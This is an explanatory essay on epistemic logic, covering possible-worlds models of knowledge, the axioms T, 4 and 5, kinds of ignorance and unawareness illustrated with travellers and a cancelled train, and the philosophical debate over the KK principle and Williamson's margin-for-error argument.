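# Knowledge about knowledge: awareness, ignorance and oblivion in epistemic logic

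## Which states of knowledge and ignorance are to be told apart?

Epistemic logic studies knowledge and belief. Its basic operator, K, attaches to a sentence. If p stands for "it is raining", Kp means "the agent knows that it is raining". Kp is also a sentence, so K can attach to it too. KKp means "the agent knows that she knows that it is raining", and K¬Kp means "the agent knows that she does not know that it is raining" (¬ means "not"). The level of a formula is the number of nested K operators. With a separate operator for each person, such formulas can also describe what people know about one another's knowledge.

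Medieval logicians already worked on rules of this kind, and Ralph Strode set out a general system of them in 1387. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), the modern subject began in 1951 with the work of Georg Henrik von Wright. Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) then explained K in terms of possible worlds, as most authors still do. Von Wright's *Deontic Logic* (1957, first published in 1951) sorted propositions into the verified (known to be true), the falsified (known to be false) and the undecided. These categories have only one level, so they don't distinguish someone who knows that a question is undecided for her from someone who doesn't.

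Suppose the 9:15 train is cancelled. Ann has read the departures board, so she knows that the train is cancelled, and she knows that she knows. Ben has not read the board and knows that he does not know whether the train is running. Carla has an old timetable and is sure that the train is running. She thinks she knows this, but she is wrong. Dev lives in another city and has never heard of the train.

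Ben, Carla and Dev don't know that the 9:15 train is cancelled, but only Ben knows that he is ignorant. Carla doesn't realise it because she believes she has the answer, and Dev doesn't because he has never considered the question. If someone asks them whether the train is running, Carla will say yes. Dev will say that he has no idea, but he will no longer be in his original state, because the question will have made him think about the train.

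*Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) opens a chapter with an Arabian proverb that divides men into four sorts. The wise man knows and knows that he knows. The simple man does not know and knows that he does not. The man who is asleep knows but does not know that he knows. The fool does not know and does not know that he does not know. In the example, Ann is wise, Ben is simple, and nobody is asleep, though whether anyone ever is asleep in this sense is disputed. The proverb classes both Carla and Dev as fools, but it would be useful to tell them apart.

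### Ignorance that, ignorance whether

Philosophers disagree about what ignorance is. Fan (2025), in *Axiomatizing Rumsfeld Ignorance*, distinguishes three accounts. On the standard view, being ignorant of a proposition means not knowing it. On the new view, it means lacking a true belief in it. On this view, a passenger who correctly guesses that her train is cancelled, and believes her guess, is not ignorant of the cancellation, even if a lucky guess is not knowledge. On the logical view, being ignorant of a proposition means knowing neither it nor its negation.

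The standard view has an awkward result for Ann. She does not know that the train is running, for the good reason that it isn't, and so she counts as ignorant that it is running. The logical view avoids this by making ignorance a matter of *whether*. In symbols, with ∧ for "and", ignorance whether p is

Ip = ¬Kp ∧ ¬K¬p.

From now on, let p be "the 9:15 is cancelled". Ben satisfies Ip. Carla does too, although she would deny it. She doesn't know p, because she believes ¬p, and she doesn't know ¬p, because ¬p is false and nobody can know a falsehood.

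I, like K, can appear inside another operator, so we can distinguish several states of knowledge and ignorance about one's own ignorance. Recognised ignorance, which is Ben's state, is KIp. Unrecognised ignorance is Ip ∧ ¬KIp: the agent is ignorant whether p and does not know that she is. The philosopher Kit Fine calls this Rumsfeld ignorance, after Donald Rumsfeld, the American politician who spoke of "unknown unknowns". Second-order ignorance, the state that most interested Fine (2017) in *Ignorance of ignorance*, is IIp, ignorance whether one is ignorant whether p. It is defined differently from unrecognised ignorance, but the two coincide in some logics.

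### Possible worlds

To say when such formulas are true, one needs a model. A model consists of a set of possible worlds, a record of which basic propositions are true in each world, and an accessibility relation, which one can draw as arrows between worlds. An arrow from w to v means that in w the agent's information does not rule out v. The clause for knowledge is then:

Kp is true at w if and only if p is true at every world accessible from w.

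Two worlds are enough to model three of the travellers. In w, the actual world, the train is cancelled; in v it is running. Ann can tell the worlds apart, so for her each world has an arrow only to itself. Ben can't, so for him each world has arrows to both. For Carla, w has arrows to both worlds, but v has an arrow only to itself.

We start with Ann and evaluate KKp at w from the inside out. The only world accessible from w is w itself, and p is true there, so Kp is true at w. Since Kp is true at the only accessible world, KKp is also true at w.

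For Ben, we check K¬Kp. From w he has access to v, where p is false, so Kp is false at w. From v he has access to the same two worlds, so Kp is false there too. This makes ¬Kp true at every world he has access to, so K¬Kp is true at w. The same reasoning with ¬p in place of p gives K¬K¬p. Together these give KIp, which is recognised ignorance.

At w, Carla has access to one world where p is true and one where it is false, so Ip is true. At v, she has access only to v, where the train is running, so she knows that it is running and Ip is false. Since v is accessible from w, KIp is false at w. Carla is ignorant at w and does not know it, because she cannot rule out v, where she knows that the train is running.

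But K¬Kp is true for Carla at w, as it is for Ben, because p is false at v and so she knows p in neither world. In the model, she knows that she does not know that the train is cancelled. (Outside the model one might doubt this, since she would reach that true conclusion from a false premise.) She does not, however, know that she does not know that the train is *running*. So to separate Carla from Ben, one has to test both halves of KIp, not just K¬Kp.

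KKp can fail too, in a model with three worlds. Suppose that Ann never saw the board and heard the cancellation over a bad loudspeaker. In w she heard it well enough to rule out that the train is running. In a third world, u, the train is also cancelled, but she heard so little that she cannot rule out v. She can't tell w from u. At w she has access to w and u, and p is true in both, so Kp is true. At u she also has access to v, where p is false, so Kp is false. Since u is accessible from w, KKp is false at w. At w, then, Ann knows that p but doesn't know that she knows it, like the sleeper in the proverb.

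### The same operator on events, and several agents at once

Economists and game theorists usually work with sets in place of formulas. An event E is a set of states of the world, and the knowledge operator turns one event into another:

K(E) is the set of states at which the agent's possible states all lie in E.

Let E be the event that the train is cancelled, which is {w} in the two-world model. For Ann, K(E) is {w}. For Ben and Carla, K(E) is empty because both consider v possible at each state. Ignorance of whether E holds is also an event, consisting of the states in neither K(E) nor K of the complement of E. For Ben this event is the whole set {w, v}, and K({w, v}) = {w, v}, so he knows of his ignorance at both states. For Carla it is {w}, and K({w}) is empty, so she does not know of her ignorance at w.

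As Fagin and colleagues define it, the event-based approach gives each agent a partition, which divides the states into cells that do not overlap. At each state, the agent considers possible exactly the states in the same cell. Ann's and Ben's possible states form partitions, but Carla's do not, because {w, v} and {v} overlap without being the same. A textbook that starts from partitions therefore excludes people like Carla by assumption.

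Each person has their own accessibility relation and knowledge operator, K_a for Ann and K_b for Ben. In the two-world model, Ben knows that Ann knows whether the train is running, since she knows at w that it is cancelled and at v that it is not. This may be more than we want to assume. A three-world model in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy avoids this assumption. We now suppose that Ben has read the board too but does not know whether Ann has. The train is cancelled in the first two worlds and running in the third, and Ann has read the board only in the first. Ben cannot tell the first world from the second, and Ann cannot tell the second from the third. In the first world, both know that the train is cancelled (p), but Ben does not know that Ann knows it: K_a p ∧ K_b p ∧ ¬K_b K_a p.

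The facts about the train are the same in the first two worlds, but the two worlds must stay separate. Merging them would give Ann access to the world where the train is running, and she would lose her knowledge. A world in this kind of model therefore specifies both the facts about trains and who can rule out what.

### Four axioms and what each requires of the arrows

So far we have drawn the arrows to fit the story. Logicians mostly start instead from general principles of knowledge and work out which arrows those principles require. Four axioms matter here, and each has a traditional name.

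| Axiom | Formula | Condition on accessibility |
|---|---|---|
| K | K(p → q) → (Kp → Kq) | none |
| T | Kp → p | reflexive: every world has an arrow to itself |
| 4, positive introspection | Kp → KKp | transitive: if w has an arrow to t and t to u, then w has an arrow to u |
| 5, negative introspection | ¬Kp → K¬Kp | Euclidean: if w has arrows to t and to u, then t has an arrow to u |

Axiom K holds in every possible-worlds model, wherever the arrows go, because if p → q and p are both true in every accessible world, so is q. There is also a rule that whatever is true in all worlds of a model is known in all of them. Together they imply that every agent knows all the logical consequences of what she knows. Von Wright had rejected the corresponding principle for his verified propositions, arguing that a tautology may be true without our knowing it. The usual reply is to read Kp as implicit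 knowledge, meaning that p follows from the agent's information.

Axiom T separates knowledge from belief. If every world w is accessible from itself, nothing false at w can be known there. Fagin and colleagues describe a father, Fred, who refuses to consider it possible that his son takes drugs, although the son does. The actual world is missing from those Fred considers possible, so what he claims to "know" is only a belief. One could likewise draw Carla's beliefs with a single arrow from w to v, but her *knowledge* also needs the loop at w.

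For axiom 4, suppose that Kp is true at w, and let t and u be any worlds with arrows from w to t and from t to u. By transitivity u is accessible from w, so p is true at u. Hence Kp is true at t, and since t could be any world accessible from w, KKp is true at w. The loudspeaker model is not transitive, because it has arrows from w to u and from u to v but none from w to v.

For axiom 5, suppose that Kp is false at w. Then p is false at some world u accessible from w. By the Euclidean condition, every world t accessible from w has an arrow to u, so Kp is false at every such t, and the agent knows at w that she does not know p. Carla's model breaks this condition because w has arrows to v and to itself, which requires an arrow from v to w, but there is none.

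These matches hold for frames, meaning the worlds and arrows with the facts left open. A particular model can satisfy an axiom even if its arrows lack the matching property. In an example from Fagin and colleagues, two worlds have the same facts, and each has an arrow only to the second world. Everything known in that model is true, although the first world has no arrow to itself.

The logic T has axioms K and T, S4 adds axiom 4, and S5 adds axiom 5. Axiom 4 is redundant in S5. Suppose accessibility is reflexive and Euclidean, and w has an arrow to t. Since w also has an arrow to itself, t has one back to w, so every arrow runs both ways. If t also has an arrow to u, then t has arrows to both w and u, so w has one to u. Accessibility is therefore an equivalence relation that divides the worlds into cells, as in the economists' partitions.

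### Which states exist in T, S4 and S5

| State | T | S4 | S5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge without reflective knowledge: Kp ∧ ¬KKp | Exists: accessibility need not be transitive (Ann at the loudspeaker) | Absent: axiom 4 leads from Kp to KKp | Absent: axiom 4 follows from T and 5 |
| Reflective knowledge: KKp | Exists, and is stronger than Kp | Exists, but is the same as Kp | Exists, but is the same as Kp |
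| Recognised ignorance: KIp | Exists: Ben has access to both worlds from each | Exists: Ben's arrows are transitive | Exists, and is the same as Ip, by axiom 5 |
| Unrecognised ignorance: Ip ∧ ¬KIp | Exists: Carla has access to a world where she knows | Exists: Carla's arrows are reflexive and transitive | Absent: axiom 5 leads from Ip to KIp |
| Second-order ignorance: IIp | Exists, even in someone who knows p | Exists, but is the same as unrecognised ignorance | Absent: an agent always knows whether she is ignorant |
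| Oblivion | Not marked: the language has only K to describe Dev | Not marked, for the same reason | Not marked, and Dev becomes indistinguishable from Ben |

In S4, knowledge and reflective knowledge are equivalent, because KKp follows from Kp by axiom 4 and Kp follows from KKp by axiom T. Any longer string of Ks, such as KKKp, is also equivalent to Kp. Von Wright (1957), in *Interpretations of Modal Logic*, described the same pattern for necessity. In S4 the necessary is identical with the necessarily necessary, and in S5 the not necessary is also identical with the necessarily not necessary. He thought that logical intuition gave little guidance on whether to accept these identities, largely because phrases like "possibly possible" are hardly used outside modal logic. This reason is weaker for knowledge, since "She doesn't know that she doesn't know" is ordinary English and people have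 views about whom it describes.

Showing that S5 rules out unrecognised ignorance takes one more step. If Ip is true, the agent knows neither p nor ¬p. Axiom 5, applied to each, gives K¬Kp and K¬K¬p. Someone who knows two things knows their conjunction, so the agent knows ¬Kp ∧ ¬K¬p, which is Ip. In Carla's model, this means adding an arrow from v back to w. She then no longer knows at v that the train is running, and her arrows are the same as Ben's, so the model gives them the same state of knowledge.

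Adding an operator B for belief does not solve the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 1993 result by Voorbraak: if axiom 5 holds for knowledge, and people believe whatever they know and have no contradictory beliefs, then nobody can believe that she knows something false. Carla believes that she knows the train is running, but it isn't, so she doesn't know it. By axiom 5 she knows that she doesn't know it, so she also believes that she doesn't, which contradicts her first belief.

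In T, second-order ignorance can occur without ordinary ignorance, as in the loudspeaker model. At w Ann knows p, so she is not ignorant whether p. At u she is, and since she can't tell w from u, at w she is ignorant whether she is ignorant. In S4, second-order ignorance requires ordinary ignorance, because whoever knows p, or knows ¬p, knows that she does, and so knows that she is not ignorant. According to *Fitchean Ignorance and First-order Ignorance* (2023), ordinary and second-order ignorance together imply unrecognised ignorance, whatever conditions are placed on the model. The converse needs only axiom T, since someone who is ignorant cannot know that she isn't.

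The right logic for knowledge depends partly on whose knowledge it is. Fagin and colleagues deny that there is one true notion of knowledge. They prefer S5 for many of their applications, where an agent's information fixes what she considers possible. For example, a card player who holds the ace knows exactly which deals are still open. Hintikka, whose view comes closest to S4, accepted axiom 4 and rejected axiom 5. He argued that a situation in which one has learned more is an alternative to one's present situation, but the present situation is not an alternative to that one, because one knows less in the present situation. Carla's arrow from w to v runs one way for the same reason. Fred, the father in the textbook, has a similar one-way arrow. His wife told him that she was visiting Alice, but he has forgotten and thinks she may have said Bob. If she had said Bob, with whom she had just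 quarrelled, he would have remembered it.

Dev is the hard case for all three logics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that standard epistemic logic fixes its basic propositions at the outset and assumes that they are all the propositions there are for the agent. With Ben's arrows, Dev would know that he is ignorant about a train he has never heard of. With Carla's, he might, for all he can tell, be in a world where he knows that the 9:15 is running. Neither set of arrows describes him, and attempts to define his state with a more complex combination of K and ¬ face the same assumption.

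### "Awareness" and "oblivion"

Most of the literature calls Dev's state "unawareness", but "aware" has other meanings. In everyday English, being aware that the train is cancelled means knowing it. Fagin and colleagues discuss children who must work out from one another's answers whether their own foreheads are muddy. There, being "aware" of the consequences of one's information means being able to compute them, so a slow child who has all the evidence can lack awareness. In the sense used for Dev's state, being aware of p only means having p in mind, which does not imply reflective knowledge. Ben is aware of the train without knowing whether it runs, and Carla is aware of it too, though she is wrong about whether it runs.

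"Oblivion" can also mean forgetting. Dev hasn't forgotten the 9:15, because he never heard of it. In early papers on groups of agents, "implicit knowledge" means what the members would know if they pooled their information, which is now called distributed knowledge.

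## Does someone who knows always know that she knows?

Philosophers call axiom 4 the KK principle. According to it, nobody can know something without knowing that she knows it, as Ann did at the loudspeaker. Hintikka counted Plato, Aristotle, Aquinas and Spinoza among its supporters. The principle also has some intuitive appeal, as Das and Salow (2018) explain in *Transparency and the KK Principle*. It would be strange to think "It's raining, but I take no view on whether I know that it is". If KK fails, a perfectly rational person could be right to think this.

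Someone who knows p may never have asked herself whether she knows it. If knowledge requires belief, she then doesn't know that she knows. Many defenders have therefore adopted a weaker claim, that whoever knows p is *in a position* to know that she knows it. Roughly, if she formed the belief that she knows p, she would know that she does, without needing any new evidence.

### Hintikka's strong sense of "know"

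Hintikka argued for KK in 1962 and returned to the argument in 1970. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* reconstructs it as follows. Call evidence for p conclusive if, once you have it, no further inquiry could give you a reason to stop believing p. Suppose knowledge requires conclusive evidence, and Ann's evidence for the cancellation leaves open that she doesn't know of it. Then further inquiry could reveal to her that she doesn't know, which would be a reason to stop believing, since one should not believe what one doesn't know. So her evidence was not conclusive. Conclusive evidence for p must therefore rule out that one doesn't know p.

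The argument depends on a strict rule about belief, but many people would go on believing something very likely after learning that they did not, strictly speaking, know it. The argument also depends on a demanding sense of "know". Departures boards are sometimes wrong, so Ann, who has only read the board, does not know in this sense that her train is cancelled.

Hintikka accepted that the strong sense of "know" was demanding, and he used this to answer objections. One objection was that small children and animals know things although they lack the concept of knowledge. He replied that they know things in the everyday sense, and that he was defending KK only for the strong sense. He thought many philosophers used the strong sense, but by 1970 he was arguing that they should not. It requires conclusive evidence, which makes further inquiry pointless, and he held, following Karl Popper, that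 philosophers and scientists should keep inquiring.

On a weaker account, knowledge is roughly true belief produced by a reliable process. Ann's eyesight can then give her knowledge even if she has no idea how reliable it is and so cannot tell that she knows. This is the usual reason for rejecting KK. Several of the defences below accept an account of this kind and try to keep KK anyway.

### Why a machine gets the principle for free

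Computer scientists often ascribe knowledge to a machine based on its internal state. A machine can't distinguish two worlds if its internal state is the same in both, and it knows whatever is true in every world it can't distinguish from the actual one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates this interpretation to 1984 at the latest.

*Intransitivity and Vagueness* (Halpern 2018, first version 2004) describes a robot that measures the sugar in a cup of coffee. In the simplest case, 0 to 9 grains give a reading of 0, 10 to 19 grains give a reading of 1, and so on. If the reading is 1, the robot knows that there are at least 10 grains, because that is true in every world with that reading. It knows this in each of those worlds, since its reading is the same in all of them, so it also knows that it knows. The robot needs no part that inspects its own memory, because KK requires only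 a transitive relation between worlds, and "has the same internal state as" is transitive. The relation is also symmetric, so when the robot doesn't know something, it knows that it doesn't (negative introspection).

The robot here "knows" whatever its state carries information about. Applied to people, this standard may count too much as knowledge. Williamson, in *The KK Principle and Rotational Symmetry*, observes that the total state of your body carries exact information about your blood pressure, yet you still have to measure it. Carrying information differs little from having it available in a robot whose program can use the exact reading, but the difference can be large in a person.

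### Williamson's argument

Timothy Williamson's *Knowledge and its Limits* (2000) contains the best-known argument against KK. It concerns a Mr Magoo, who judges the height of a distant tree by eye. In the version here, Ann looks at a tree that is 20 metres tall, and heights come in whole metres. The argument has five premises:

- Start: Ann knows that the tree is not 0 metres tall.
- Margin: for every i, if the tree is i + 1 metres tall, Ann does not know that it is not i metres tall. Ann knows that this is so.
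- Closure: Ann knows whatever follows from things she knows.
- KK: if Ann knows something, she knows that she knows it.
- Truth: whatever Ann knows is true.

By Start, Ann knows that the tree is not 0 metres tall, and by KK she knows that she knows this. By Margin, she also knows that if the tree were 1 metre tall, she would not know that it isn't 0 metres tall. Together these imply that the tree is not 1 metre tall, so by Closure she knows that too. The same reasoning, repeated metre by metre, leads to her knowing that the tree is not 20 metres tall. But it is 20 metres tall, which contradicts Truth.

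Nobody wants to give up Truth, and denying Start means saying that Ann can't see the tree. That leaves Margin, Closure or KK to reject, and Williamson rejects KK.

Margin rests on the idea that knowledge must be safe, meaning that one could not easily have been wrong. Das and Salow illustrate it with a Magoo who could easily make the same judgement about a tree up to 5 inches shorter. When he looks at a 100-inch tree, he can know at most that it is at least 95 inches tall. If he believed that it was at least 98, he could easily have believed the same of a 95-inch tree and been wrong. For the same reason, he could know at most that a 98-inch tree is at least 93 inches tall. If he believes that he *knows* the 100-inch tree to be at least 95, he could easily have believed this about the 98-inch tree, where he would not have known it. His belief that he knows is therefore unsafe, even though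 his belief about the tree's height is safe. This version of the argument does not need the long chain of inferences.

Williamson's book also gives a broader argument, about a person who feels freezing at dawn, warms up very slowly and feels hot by noon, paying attention to how she feels throughout. If she knows at one moment that she feels cold, she must still feel cold a millisecond later, or she could too easily have been wrong. If she always knew when she felt cold, then feeling cold at any moment would imply feeling cold a millisecond later, and she would still feel cold at noon. So at some moment she feels cold but is not in a position to know it. Williamson extends this argument to everything one can gain or lose gradually, including knowledge. Brian Weatherson and Earl Conee replied that feeling cold may be the same state as believing that one feels cold. Both grant that this reply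 doesn't defend KK, because people can believe that they know something when they don't.

### The tree in numbers

The other four premises can be true together, as they are in a small model. The worlds are the possible heights in whole metres, and Ann cannot rule out any height within 1 metre of the true one. If the tree is 20 metres tall, for example, she has access to the worlds 19, 20 and 21. Let p now be "the tree is at least 10 metres tall".

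The lowest height that Ann can't rule out is one metre below the true one, so Kp holds from 11 metres up. KKp requires Kp to hold at every height she can't rule out, so it holds from 12 metres up. Each further K raises the threshold by a metre, so p preceded by n Ks holds from 10 + n metres up.

| Height in metres | p | Kp | KKp | KKKp | Ignorant whether p (Ip) | Knows that she is (KIp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
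| 8 | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| 9 | no | no | no | no | yes | no |
| 10 | yes | no | no | no | yes | no |
| 11 | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| 12 | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| 13 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

When the tree is 9 or 10 metres tall, Ann is ignorant whether p, and she doesn't know that she is ignorant. If the tree is 9 metres tall, she can't rule out that it is 8, in which case she would know that it is shorter than 10. If it is 10 metres tall, she can't rule out that it is 11, in which case she would know that it is at least 10.

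If the tree is 20 metres tall, Williamson's chain of reasoning fails at a specific step. Ann knows that the tree is not 18 metres tall, but she doesn't know that she knows it, because she can't rule out that the tree is 19 metres tall, and if it were, she wouldn't know that it is not 18. So she never concludes that it is not 19.

In Williamson's later paper, KK fails even in a less crude model, in which an observer looks at an unmarked clock with a single hand. The observer can rule out some positions of the hand but can't detect a very small rotation. Williamson allows worlds to differ in any number of other ways, including how good the observer's eyesight is, and requires mainly that the whole set-up treat all positions alike. If small rotations are undetectable everywhere, a chain of them leads from the true position to one that the observer can rule out. Accessibility is then not transitive,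 so KK fails.

If someone can know something without knowing that she knows it, this may also explain the surprise examination paradox. A teacher announces a surprise exam for next term. The pupils argue that it can't be on the last day, because they would know the evening before that it was coming. They then exclude the day before in the same way, and so on back to the start of term. But to exclude the second-to-last day, they must know that their reasoning about the last day works, and to exclude the day before that, they must know that they know this. Each earlier day requires another level of knowledge, so they might exclude the last few days but not the whole term. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects this with a rise in standards, since a person who is asked whether she *knows* what she has just said will usually check it more strictly.

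More levels do not always mean better knowledge, however. Salow's *Iterated Knowledge Isn't Better Knowledge* describes someone who counts 350 people in a lecture room. Her count is exact, but counts like hers are often out by up to 5, so she knows only that there are between 345 and 355 people. If there were 355, her count would be out by 5 and she would know only that there were between 340 and 360. This wider range is therefore all she knows that she knows, and each further level adds another 5 at both ends. A trustworthy oracle then tells her that her count is not out by any number from 1 to 5. Now she knows that there are exactly 350 people, and therefore at most 355, at as many levels as she knows the oracle to be reliable. Yet the oracle would have given the same answer if there had been 356, so it gave her no new support for "at most 355".

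The trick also works in the tree example. When the tree is 11 metres tall, Ann knows p but doesn't know that she knows it. If she then learns that the tree is not exactly 10 metres tall, she knows p at every level, although she has only ruled out one of the heights at which p is true. Salow thinks that such cases lend KK some support. An opponent of KK can accept them and conclude only that levels don't measure how good someone's knowledge is.

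### Replies to the argument

Moeller (2014), in *Defeasible Knowledge*, rejects Closure, arguing that the version Williamson needs conflicts with the fact that new evidence can destroy knowledge. Rejecting Closure blocks the long derivation but doesn't establish KK. Das and Salow's version of the Magoo case never uses Closure, and in the metre model Closure holds while KK fails.

Other critics object to the safety requirement behind Margin. Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh describe a man who drinks a glass of pure water beside a woman who has just won the lottery. If she had lost, as she nearly did, she would have poisoned the water out of spite. The man could easily have been wrong, yet Neta and Rohrbaugh think he knows the water is pure. Anyone who agrees must reject safety, at least in the simple form that supports Margin.

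*Mr. Magoo's mistake* (2008) traces the problem to an ambiguity in the key premise, and Dokic and Égré (2009), in *Margin for error and the transparency of knowledge*, reject a margin for reflective knowledge. A margin is plausible for what Ann can tell by looking, but she may know more by combining what she sees with what she knows about her eyesight. If Margin covers only sight, the chain stops after one step. Suppose the tree is 20 metres tall and Ann sees that it is not 18. If she knows that she sees this, she can infer that it is not 19, since she could not have seen it if the tree had been 19. But she has inferred this rather than seen it, so the margin for sight takes her no further.

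The result is still odd, since by the same reasoning she can rule out 21 and so work out the exact height from a blurred view. She can do this because, in the simple model, the true height alone determines what she sees.

Halpern drops that assumption. A more realistic sensor errs by up to 4 grains before it rounds down, so a cup with 16 grains can give a reading of 1 or 2. A cup with 15 grains never gives a 2. If there are 16 grains and the reading is 2, a robot that knows how its sensor works knows that there aren't 15, and Margin is false. (Halpern's own operator stands for what an agent reports, but it takes the place of Williamson's "know".)

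One can change the tree model in the same way, so that Ann's impression of the height may be up to 1 metre off but she knows exactly what her impression is. If her impression is 11 metres, she knows p, knows that she knows it, and so on, even if the tree is exactly 10 metres tall. If her impression is 9 or 10 metres, she does not know whether p is true, and she knows that she does not know.

Robert Stalnaker and Daniel Greco also reject Margin, using an account of knowledge based on normal conditions. On this account, Ann knows p if conditions are normal and anyone in her state would be right about p in normal conditions. Suppose that her impression normally comes only from trees between 18 and 22 metres tall. If conditions are normal, she knows that the tree is in that range. Anyone else with the same impression in normal conditions would know this too, so her impression also carries the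 information that she knows. If the tree is exactly 18 metres tall, she knows that it isn't 17, because a 17-metre tree would give her that impression only in abnormal conditions, such as a strange mist.

Williamson has two objections to this defence. First, what is normal can change. Shortly after it had become normal for women to vote, it was not yet normal for this to be normal. Second, the defence depends on the step from "normally" to "normally, normally", which has the same form as the step from Kp to KKp.

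The other objection also uses the clock example. Suppose the observer's internal state is the same when the hand points to 12:00 as when it points to 12:01. No position on the unmarked face is special, so her state must also be the same at 12:01 and 12:02, and so on all the way round. She would then learn nothing by looking at the clock. If she does learn something, her state must differ between any two positions, however close. On this account she also always knows which state she is in, so she would have perfectly fine-grained knowledge of herself.

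Halpern's robot avoids this problem because its sensor has fixed cut-off points and the robot can have an exact record of them. People have no such record. Whether KK holds therefore depends on how we idealise the agent. As the metre model shows, an agent who reasons perfectly but has blurred eyesight can still violate KK. The principle holds again if she also has exact access to her own state, which Williamson's opponents have to assume.

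Das and Salow try to defend KK without an inner eye of this kind. When you wonder whether to take your address book on holiday, you go through your friends, remember where each one lives, and conclude that you know their addresses. You think about the addresses, not about your mind. The rule you follow is "If p, believe that you know that p", and whenever you apply it to something you know, the belief you form is true.

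The difficulty is that Magoo could easily have applied this rule to the 98-inch tree and formed a false belief. Das and Salow reply that this belief would have had a different basis, because he would have started from something he believed but did not know. They compare this to an ordinary deduction in which a woman sees a sheep in a field and infers that there is a sheep or a cow in it. The sheep nearly escaped a moment earlier. If it had, someone would have told her falsely that there was a sheep in the field, and she would have drawn the same conclusion, which would then have been false. She still knows the conclusion when she infers it from seeing the sheep.

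But the woman's error would have started from what someone told her, while Magoo's would have started from eyesight, just like his actual belief. Das and Salow answer that citing eyesight is a mistake, since an inference turns out true because its premise was *known*. Williamson objects that "has the same basis as" is transitive, whereas the resemblance between beliefs that it should capture is not. In the clock example, sameness of basis would either group all the positions together or separate every one. If resemblance replaces sameness of basis, KK no longer follows.

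### Does the principle hold for real people?

Das and Salow limit their principle to people who can apply the rule to what they know. It doesn't cover someone who lacks the concept of knowledge, or someone who can dial a friend's number but not recite it, and so can't reason from it. Nor does it cover someone who remembers that Germany won the 2014 World Cup but loses her confidence as soon as she asks herself whether she really knows.

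Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *KK is Wrong Because We Say So*, think that even a philosopher free of these problems can be a counterexample to KK. Doubting Dudley sincerely says that he knows he has hands but doesn't know it at the hundredth level. So he believes he lacks this hundredth-level knowledge. He never believes that something he knows is false, so he doesn't know that he has this knowledge. But if KK were true and he knew he had hands, he would know that he had the hundredth-level knowledge. A defender of KK must then say that Dudley doesn't know he has hands, and that neither does anyone else who rejects KK in this way.

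Greco has suggested that people's beliefs come in separate fragments, so Dudley might deny KK in the seminar room and still know elsewhere that he has hands. But Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that an opponent of KK may hold up his hands during the seminar as an example of something he knows only at lower levels. If KK holds within each fragment, this opponent doesn't know in the seminar room that he has hands.

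Weakening the principle to say that someone who knows is in a position to know that she knows helps with Dudley, who might know if he changed his mind. It doesn't help with Justine, who has read a series of brilliant papers against KK and has good evidence that she isn't in a position to know at the hundredth level that she has hands. If she formed the opposite belief on the same evidence, it would not be knowledge. One can reply that knowledge needs only reliability, whatever the evidence, but that view is controversial. The weaker principle also allows someone to know that it is raining without knowing that she knows it, so it does not by itself explain why saying so sounds strange.

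Some defenders therefore treat KK as a useful simplification that has exceptions. Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that such a simplification can't be used to model anyone who disagrees with KK.

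## What can someone know about her own ignorance?

Ben knows that he is ignorant of whether his train is cancelled. Carla is ignorant too but doesn't know it, because she thinks she has the answer. If the KK principle holds, she also can't know that she can't tell whether she is ignorant. But "ignorance" has several meanings, and under some of them a person can't even know that she is ignorant.

### Four conditions called ignorance

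Let p again be "the 9:15 is cancelled", which is true. The least demanding condition is not knowing that p, written ¬Kp. Ignorance whether p, written Ip, also requires not knowing that p is false. In 2004, Wiebe van der Hoek and Alessio Lomuscio built a logic of ignorance with I as a basic operator instead of an abbreviation. A proposition p is an unknown truth if it is true and the agent doesn't know it, written p ∧ ¬Kp. Someone may also disbelieve a truth, as Carla does when she believes that the train is running.

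If p is an unknown truth, the agent doesn't know p, and she can't know ¬p because it is false, so she is ignorant whether p. Conversely, if she is ignorant whether p, then one of p and ¬p is true and she doesn't know it. With ∨ for "or",

Ip ↔ (p ∧ ¬Kp) ∨ (¬p ∧ ¬K¬p).

Disbelief is harder to express with accessible worlds alone. In *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026) describe an operator on which someone is disbelievingly ignorant of p at w if p is true at w and false at every *other* world accessible from w. Their example is a woman who believes that her brother is in Rome when he isn't. Carla meets the condition, since her only other accessible world is v, where the train is running. But Ben also meets it, because he has the same arrows from w, and Ann meets it trivially, because she has no other accessible world. When the arrows stand for knowledge, as they do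 here, it is clearer to add a belief operator B and write p ∧ B¬p.

### Lack of knowledge or lack of true belief?

The standard view equates ignorance with a lack of knowledge, while the new view, which Rik Peels defends, equates it with a lack of true belief. The standard view counts Ann as ignorant that the train is running, although she knows that it isn't. Kubyshkina and Petrolo report that several philosophers deny that such cases are ignorance. One can agree with them and keep most of the standard view by defining ignorance as not knowing a *truth*.

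The harder cases are true beliefs that fall short of knowledge, such as lucky guesses. Suppose another traveller, Ella, believes the 9:15 is cancelled only because she has a grudge against the railway company and expects the worst of it. Like a lucky guesser, she is ignorant of the cancellation only on the standard view, which some dictionaries support by defining ignorance as a lack of knowledge. Duncan Pritchard's normative view adds that the lack must result from failing to meet an intellectual obligation. On that view, Dev, who had no reason to find out about a train in another city, is not ignorant of its cancellation.

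Peels distinguishes six forms that a lack of true belief can take, according to the review of his *Ignorance: A Philosophical Study* (2023) in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The examples here are new.

| Form | The person's state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disbelieving | She believes the opposite | Carla |
| Suspending | She suspends judgement | Ben |
| Undecided | She has not made up her mind | A passenger still comparing two conflicting announcements |
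| Unconsidered | She has never considered the matter but would assent at once if she did | Ann, who has never thought about whether the cancelled train has wheels |
| Deep | She has never considered it, and would need more evidence to form a belief | Dev |
| Complete | She lacks the concepts or abilities to consider it | A baby on the platform |

The reviewer objects that some of these distinctions depend partly on causal history. An undecided person, for example, differs from a deeply ignorant one in having begun to deliberate. If that difference in history makes two forms of ignorance, why doesn't being caused by racial bias make another? The reviewer also proposes a seventh form, for someone who has the concepts and the evidence but has never considered the matter, and would still fail to form the true belief if she did.

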